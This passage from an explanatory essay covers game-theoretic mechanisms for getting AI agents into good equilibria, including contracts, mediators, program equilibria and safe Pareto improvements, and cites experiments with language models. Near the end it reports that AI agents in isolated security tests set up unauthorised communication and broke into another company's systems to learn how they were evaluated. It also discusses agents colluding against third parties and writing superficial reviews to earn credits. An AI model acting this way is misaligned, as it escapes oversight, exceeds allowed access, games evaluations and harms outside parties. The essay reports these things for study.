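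The caution applies especially to the agent organisations. Shen and colleagues fixed a standard in advance, but the single agents fell short of it. In a task about selling painkillers, for example, single agents that didn't refuse scored 5.16 out of 7 on ethics, compared with 3.42 for groups. The groups may therefore have enlarged a flaw that each model already had. The much smaller gaps with Opus 4.5 fit this explanation, but the large sepsis gaps that Srinivasan and colleagues found with newer models don't fit it well. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's behaviour as their target and measure how far teams depart from it, so their method doesn't require the single agent to be perfect.

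The other studies have different limitations. The energy agents lost the supply they were instructed to protect, so poor individual planning could be to blame. In the public goods games, no human principal had asked the models to pursue the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, the principals do state what they want, but the benchmark scores models by the total payoff of both sides. So none of these experiments directly tests whether perfectly aligned agents reach bad equilibria. They do show, as Großmann also concludes, that safety training and shared objectives don't necessarily produce good behaviour in a group.

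## Changing the game so that good outcomes are stable

Two agents at the lowest quality level in the quality game can't escape it by acting alone, but changing the game can help. Repeating the game, training each agent to influence how the other learns, and adding weight on total welfare to the agents' goals can all make better outcomes stable. Other remedies change what the agents can promise, which options they have, or what they know about each other, without changing their goals.

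### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a *contract* as an agreement on payments between players that depend on what they do. The payments add up to zero, so a contract moves utility between players without creating any. In the quality game, the contract needs only one clause, which requires whoever chooses the lower quality to pay the other agent the whole bonus of 4.

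Under this contract, the agent that chooses the lower quality, q, gets q, and the other gets q + 4. If they tie, each still gets q + 2. When both choose 7, an agent that drops to 6 now gets 6 instead of 9. At any lower tie, an agent that raises its quality gains 2, because q stays the same and the other agent pays. Level 7 is strictly better than level 0 whatever the other agent chooses. Once 0 is eliminated, 7 is strictly better than 1, and so on, so the elimination that used to lead down to 0 now leads up to 7. In the only equilibrium, both agents choose 7 and neither pays anything.

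A payment of 1 cancels the gain from the first undercut, but with any payment from 1 to 2, all eight ties are equilibria. At exactly 2, each agent always gets q + 2 and agrees completely with the human objective, yet the tie at 0 is still an equilibrium, as it is among agents with a shared goal. Only a payment above 2 removes it, because an agent then gains by being the one with the higher quality.

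A *mediator* is a third party that can choose on the players' behalf. It publishes its plan in advance, and each player decides whether to delegate to it. In the quality game, the mediator could choose 7 for both agents if both delegate, and 0 for an agent that delegates alone. If one agent delegates, the other gets 9 by delegating too, but at most 2 by staying out, because it then faces a 0. Both agents delegating is therefore an equilibrium. This works without payments, which helps when the players have nothing to transfer.

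Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any game where some outcome is better for every player than a given Nash equilibrium, adding contracts or a mediator creates an equilibrium with the better payoffs. But adding them doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. If one agent is going to reject the contract and choose 0, the other gains nothing by accepting it.

Both devices also need an outside power that the agents can't overrule. That power has to observe each agent's quality and collect the payment, or guarantee that the mediator follows its published plan. The agents must also agree to the contract together. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that players who can only promise payments unilaterally will not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

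### What language models do with them

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models use such mechanisms. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game about sharing the returns on an investment, and a Traveler's Dilemma with four prices. The Traveler's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the bottom right corner of the quality game's table, where both agents choose from 3 to 0.

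The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. In the contract and mediator versions, each model proposed a design, all the players voted, and they then played under the winning design. The researchers also tried repeated games with the same partner and *reputation*, where partners change every round but can see each other's recent record. In one version of reputation, players also saw the records of their partners' earlier partners.

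| Mechanism | Gain from cooperation achieved, all four games | The same after selection | Average payoff in the Traveler's Dilemma | The same after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% | 3.08 | 5.00 |
| **Reputation** | 32% | | 2.12 | |
| **Reputation with longer records** | 23% | | 2.07 | |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% | 4.00 | 5.00 |
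| **Contract** | 80% | 100% | 4.13 | 5.00 |

In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player receives 2 at the equilibrium, but both could receive 5 by both claiming 5. In a simulation of selection, users gradually switch to the models that earn more. Without a mechanism, the few cooperative models disappear. Adding a mechanism makes uncooperative models earn less, so they disappear instead.

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support a good equilibrium, but that was a poor predictor of what the models did. Reputation worked worst. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. Contracts did better, partly because one well-designed proposal was usually enough. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and after that the models had little left to work out. GPT-4o and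 the Qwen model often failed to delegate even to a good mediator.

Some models may also sign bad deals. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average payoff of 0.85, less than the 1 each player gets if nobody contributes, although the results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so averages over many combinations are more reliable than the result for any one combination. Their software also enforced every contract perfectly, something courts can't do.

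### Giving up options in turn

Agents that can't sign a contract may still be able to restrict their own future actions. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) study two players who take turns permanently giving up options before they play. Each must be able to verify that the other has done so.

In the quality game, two steps are enough. First, agent A gives up levels 5 and 6. Then agent B gives up everything except 7. To undercut B, A would now have to drop to level 4, which would give it 8, so A prefers to match B at 7 and get 9. If B committed to 7 without A giving up levels 5 and 6, A would choose 6, and B would get only 6.

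Neither agent gains by refusing its step if the other then stops disarming too. The only equilibrium of the remaining game is still (0, 0), so the agent that refused gets 2 instead of 9. A takes no risk by going first, because if B then refuses, A gets 2, the same as if nobody had disarmed. But A might refuse to go first in the hope that B will bind itself to 7 anyway. B would then get 6 instead of 2, and A would get 10.

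The Prisoner's Dilemma is harder because each agent has only one option to give up, and once one agent has given up defection, the other prefers to keep it. Deng and Conitzer's solution is to disarm gradually. The agents take turns lowering the maximum probability with which they may defect, and after each step a random draw decides whether they stop and play. The agents must not know which step is the last, because the process would then unravel backwards from it, as in a repeated game with a known last round. If the chance of stopping is 10% after each step, each agent can halve its limit on each turn and neither gains by backing out.

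Deng and Conitzer prove a kind of folk theorem for fractional disarmament that doesn't require repeating the game. Players can reach at least all feasible payoffs that give each of them more than it could guarantee itself. If players can only give up whole options, some good outcomes can't be reached, and deciding whether a particular outcome can be reached is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for all large games.

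Conitzer and Oesterheld think fractional disarmament may suit AI better than people, because developers could commit, one after another, to lines of code that rule out certain probabilities. These commitments are harder to verify than a cut in warheads, which another country can count, because a developer can keep a copy of the old program and restore it later. Their sequel, *Disarmament Games With Resource*, models removing resources instead of single strategies, which rules out every strategy that needs them. That may be easier to check, for instance if the resource is hardware.

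### Programs that read each other's code

The two charitable funds that neglected the climate could publish their agents' code, perhaps because donors demand it. Each agent could then base its choice on the other's code. In a *program game*, each principal submits a program, and the programs read each other before they act. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a *program equilibrium*.

The simplest cooperative program for the quality game chooses 7 if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and 0 otherwise. If both principals submit it, each gets 9. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program chooses 0, and the best the first can do is choose 0 as well, for a payoff of 2. The deviation that ruins the ordinary game, choosing 6 against a 7, is no longer possible, because a program that does this is not a copy and so faces a 0.

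This equilibrium is fragile. If one principal's program contains an extra comment or a different variable name, the programs don't match and both agents choose 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that agents working for different funds will probably need different code anyway, since each fund has its own causes.

One way round this is to have a program cooperate if it can prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem lets two such programs each find the proof, rather than wait for each other forever. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several programs of this type, including one that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The programs don't need identical code, but each must be able to prove things about the other's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024)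 warns that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) describes a simpler approach, which requires running the other program but not understanding it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a small probability, say 1%, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies its move.

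When two of these programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each program has a 1% chance of cooperating without simulating, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average instead of continuing forever. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before it copies that move, and so on back to the first program.

A program that always defects against this one does worse than if it cooperated. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 4 in the 1% of cases where its opponent cooperates without checking and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.03, compared with 3 for cooperating. The same idea works in the quality game if the program chooses 7 with probability 1% and otherwise copies the level the other program chooses in the simulation. A program that always chooses 6 then gets 10 in 1% of cases and 8 in the rest, for an average of 8.02, which is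 less than the 9 it would get by choosing 7.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat because both begin by cooperating and then copy the other player's last move. A chain of simulations replaces the repeated game, and the chance of another simulation replaces the chance of another round. He also shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs for a single round.

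With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, and each of those would start two more simulations 99% of the time, so the number of simulations would probably grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* gives this as the reason the method doesn't work well for larger groups.

A more basic limitation is that the principals choose the programs. Rational principals who can read code can find these equilibria, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the theory does not explain how an agent could learn to act this way by itself. In the experiments they cite, standard learning algorithms ended up defecting in program games too. Always defecting is still an equilibrium in these games, because no program gains by cooperating with one that always defects.

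### Reasoning between near-copies

Two agents built on the same model may make the same choice even if neither can read the other's code. Different people often use copies of the same software, so this case is not rare. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma assigns probability r to the other agent making the same choice. An agent that follows evidential decision theory expects a payoff of 3r if it cooperates and 4 − 3r if it defects, so it cooperates if r is above 2/3. An agent that follows causal decision theory defects even if r is 1.

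The correct decision theory is still in dispute, but a developer also needs to know which theory a trained agent will follow. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite work showing that one common type of Q-learner behaves more like a causal reasoner, and they also cite several learning methods that lead to evidential behaviour. Nobody has shown that such methods work between near-copies in complicated, asymmetric situations.

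Even if they did, mutual cooperation would not become a Nash equilibrium. A principal who secretly replaced one of two cooperating copies with a program that always defects would get 4 instead of 3, because the other copy would keep cooperating as long as it believed it was facing a copy of itself.

An agent may also have to consider whether it is a simulated copy. In an example by Conitzer and Oesterheld, one player can send $10 to another. The money triples on the way, and the second player can return part of the $30. Normally, the second player has no reason to return anything, so the first sends nothing. But suppose the first player can simulate the second beforehand. When the second player receives $30, it may be inside the simulation, where returning $15 would persuade the first player to send real money. How much it should return depends on how likely it thinks it is to be a simulation,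 and philosophers disagree about how to calculate such probabilities.

### The objection that capable agents would bargain

Clever agents might set up all these mechanisms for themselves. The online debate about Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* included a case much like the quality game. Two systems give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and their only Nash equilibrium is a ruthless competition that makes the Earth uninhabitable. One participant doubted that powerful systems would fail so obviously. They argued that an AI system that does what it predicts people would endorse on reflection will play a Nash equilibrium only if people would want it to. They also expected a system's bargaining skill to grow with its general ability, and a system that bargains badly to end up with fewer resources than its rivals.

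The first argument works better for agents that answer to the same people than for those with different principals. When both agents choose 0 in the quality game, a principal who switched only its own agent to 7 would lower its payoff from 2 to 0, so the principal has reason to endorse the 0. The argument about resources depends on the rules of the game. In the simulations by Tewolde and colleagues, selection for higher earnings increased cooperation when the models had contracts, mediators or repetition, but reduced it when they had none of these.

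In response to the argument about skill, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining can fail even between superintelligent agents, because there is usually more than one good agreement. In its main example, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather hear the other's favourite together than go alone. If each holds out for their own favourite, both go alone, and being better at bargaining doesn't determine which of them should yield.

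Three outcomes of the quality game are not Pareto-dominated. In one, both agents choose 7 and each gets 9. In the other two, one agent chooses 6 and gets 10 while the other chooses 7 and gets 6. An agent could therefore demand to be the one who chooses 6 and refuse to sign any other agreement.

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent may turn down 6, even when the alternative is 2, because it has committed itself to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. It could have acquired this commitment in training or by imitating people, who differ in what they consider fair. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse, Western students' average offers were usually 42% to 48%. Across 15 small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from 25% to 57%. If an agent trained to offer 30% meets one trained to refuse less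 than 40%, both will get nothing, although each would do well among agents like itself.

If the agents tried to agree on a standard of fairness first, they would have to bargain over it, because each standard favours one side. They might then have to bargain over how to choose a standard. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Agents can also start with different beliefs about each other, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for a bluff.

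These replies show that capable agents can fail to agree, but not that they often will. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that many agents may be reasonable enough to settle on a standard together. In the quality game, the natural choice would be (7, 7), which treats the agents equally and has the highest total. The objection is weaker where the fair outcome differs from the one with the highest total.

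The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that developers should deal with the problem before their systems interact. They have less information than their future systems will have about who would gain from a particular standard, so they have less reason to disagree about it. They could train their systems in compatible ways or build one system together. However, they would still have to agree on how to do so, and they may prefer different options, as in the Bach or Stravinsky game.

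### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on the best outcome may still avoid the worst. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the players' agents act so that no player does worse, and in some cases somebody does better, however the original agents would have played. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instruct their representatives to hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. Both countries would avoid the destruction without having to give up their claims.

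DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, work this out for programs that read each other's code. In their example, two assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

| What the assistants choose | First principal's payoff | Second principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Both choose slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Both choose slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
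| **Both choose slot 3** | 1 | 1 |
| **They choose different slots** | 0 | 0 |

The first principal prefers slot 1 and the second prefers slot 2. If each expects the other to give in, each may submit a program that accepts only its principal's preferred slot, and the meeting never takes place.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a *renegotiation* step. Each program keeps its original strategy as a default. If both programs allow renegotiation, they work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. Here, both could propose slot 3 whenever the defaults clash, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0.

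A program that is willing to renegotiate still insists on slot 1 against any program that would have given in, so its principal gives up nothing in those cases. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player always prefers a program that renegotiates. They also prove that players will accept renegotiation at least up to a guaranteed minimum, which is the lowest payoff a player gets in any outcome that isn't Pareto-dominated. For the meeting, that minimum is 1 for each player. Players can secure it without agreeing in advance on a particular improvement.

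In the quality game, the corresponding minimum would be 6 for each agent, which is what an agent gets when it chooses 7 and the other undercuts it by one step. The agents' utilities add up to 2q + 4, so if both get at least 6 on average, average quality must be at least 4. If the guarantee holds in this game, the humans would get more than half of what they could have, even if the agents never agreed on who should get the bonus.

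DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players are guaranteed nothing better than this minimum, since they can remain stuck there even if they renegotiate repeatedly. Slot 3 is itself Pareto-dominated, because slot 1 is better for the first principal and no worse for the second. The result also depends on the assumptions that programs can read each other exactly and that the players are certain nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. A program whose owner wants to discourage renegotiation could break the second assumption.

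### Institutions for agents

Most of these mechanisms deal with two agents at a time. Several works from 2026 argue that researchers should design rules for whole populations. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes aligning the entire system of interacting agents by adjusting their roles and incentives, what others can observe of them and how they are held to account. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, makes the same case for agents that share limited resources such as computing power or public databases. It collects ways people have managed shared resources, from social norms to sanctions, as candidates to test with AI agents.

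*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) draws on research into how human communities maintain cooperation. A central problem in that research is free-riding, in which people benefit from something shared without contributing to it. Törnberg's main example is scientific publishing. AI agents can write papers far faster than anyone can review them, and every paper adds to the reviewers' work. Under his proposed rule, an agent's operator earns credits for adequate reviews and spends them to submit papers. Operators must then review in order to publish, so they can no longer gain by leaving the reviewing to others.

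Törnberg expects that such a rule could go wrong if agents write superficial reviews to earn credits or approve each other's papers. He therefore suggests reviewing the reviews and choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, because agents built on the same model may repeat the same mistakes.

Human institutions can't simply be copied for AI agents. They often rely on people having one lasting identity and a reputation to lose, but an operator can copy, replace or rename an agent. Törnberg concludes that penalties have to fall on the people or organisations that run the agents. He proposes experiments in which matched populations of agents work under different rules, and describes MoltJournal, a journal for AI agents that puts five of his seven principles into practice. So far, this is a research programme that hasn't shown that the rules work.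 Reputation did poorly in tests by Tewolde and colleagues, which is a reason to run such experiments before relying on any rule.

### When cooperation is the problem

Törnberg opens with a case in which AI agents cooperated effectively, but for a purpose nobody had given them. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents were supposed to be working in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. They found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the tests were evaluated. Törnberg therefore separates what a group of agents can achieve from whether it stays within goals and limits set by people, and wants humans to keep authority over the second.

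The same danger exists with ordinary contracts. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could help agents collude at the expense of everyone else. The contract that raises quality from 0 to 7 would work just as well for the travellers in Basu's story. If whoever wrote the lower number had to pay the other $4, both would claim $100, and the airline would pay $200 instead of $4. Both travellers would gain by signing, so a court or a developer can't rely on their willingness to sign when deciding whether to enforce the contract.
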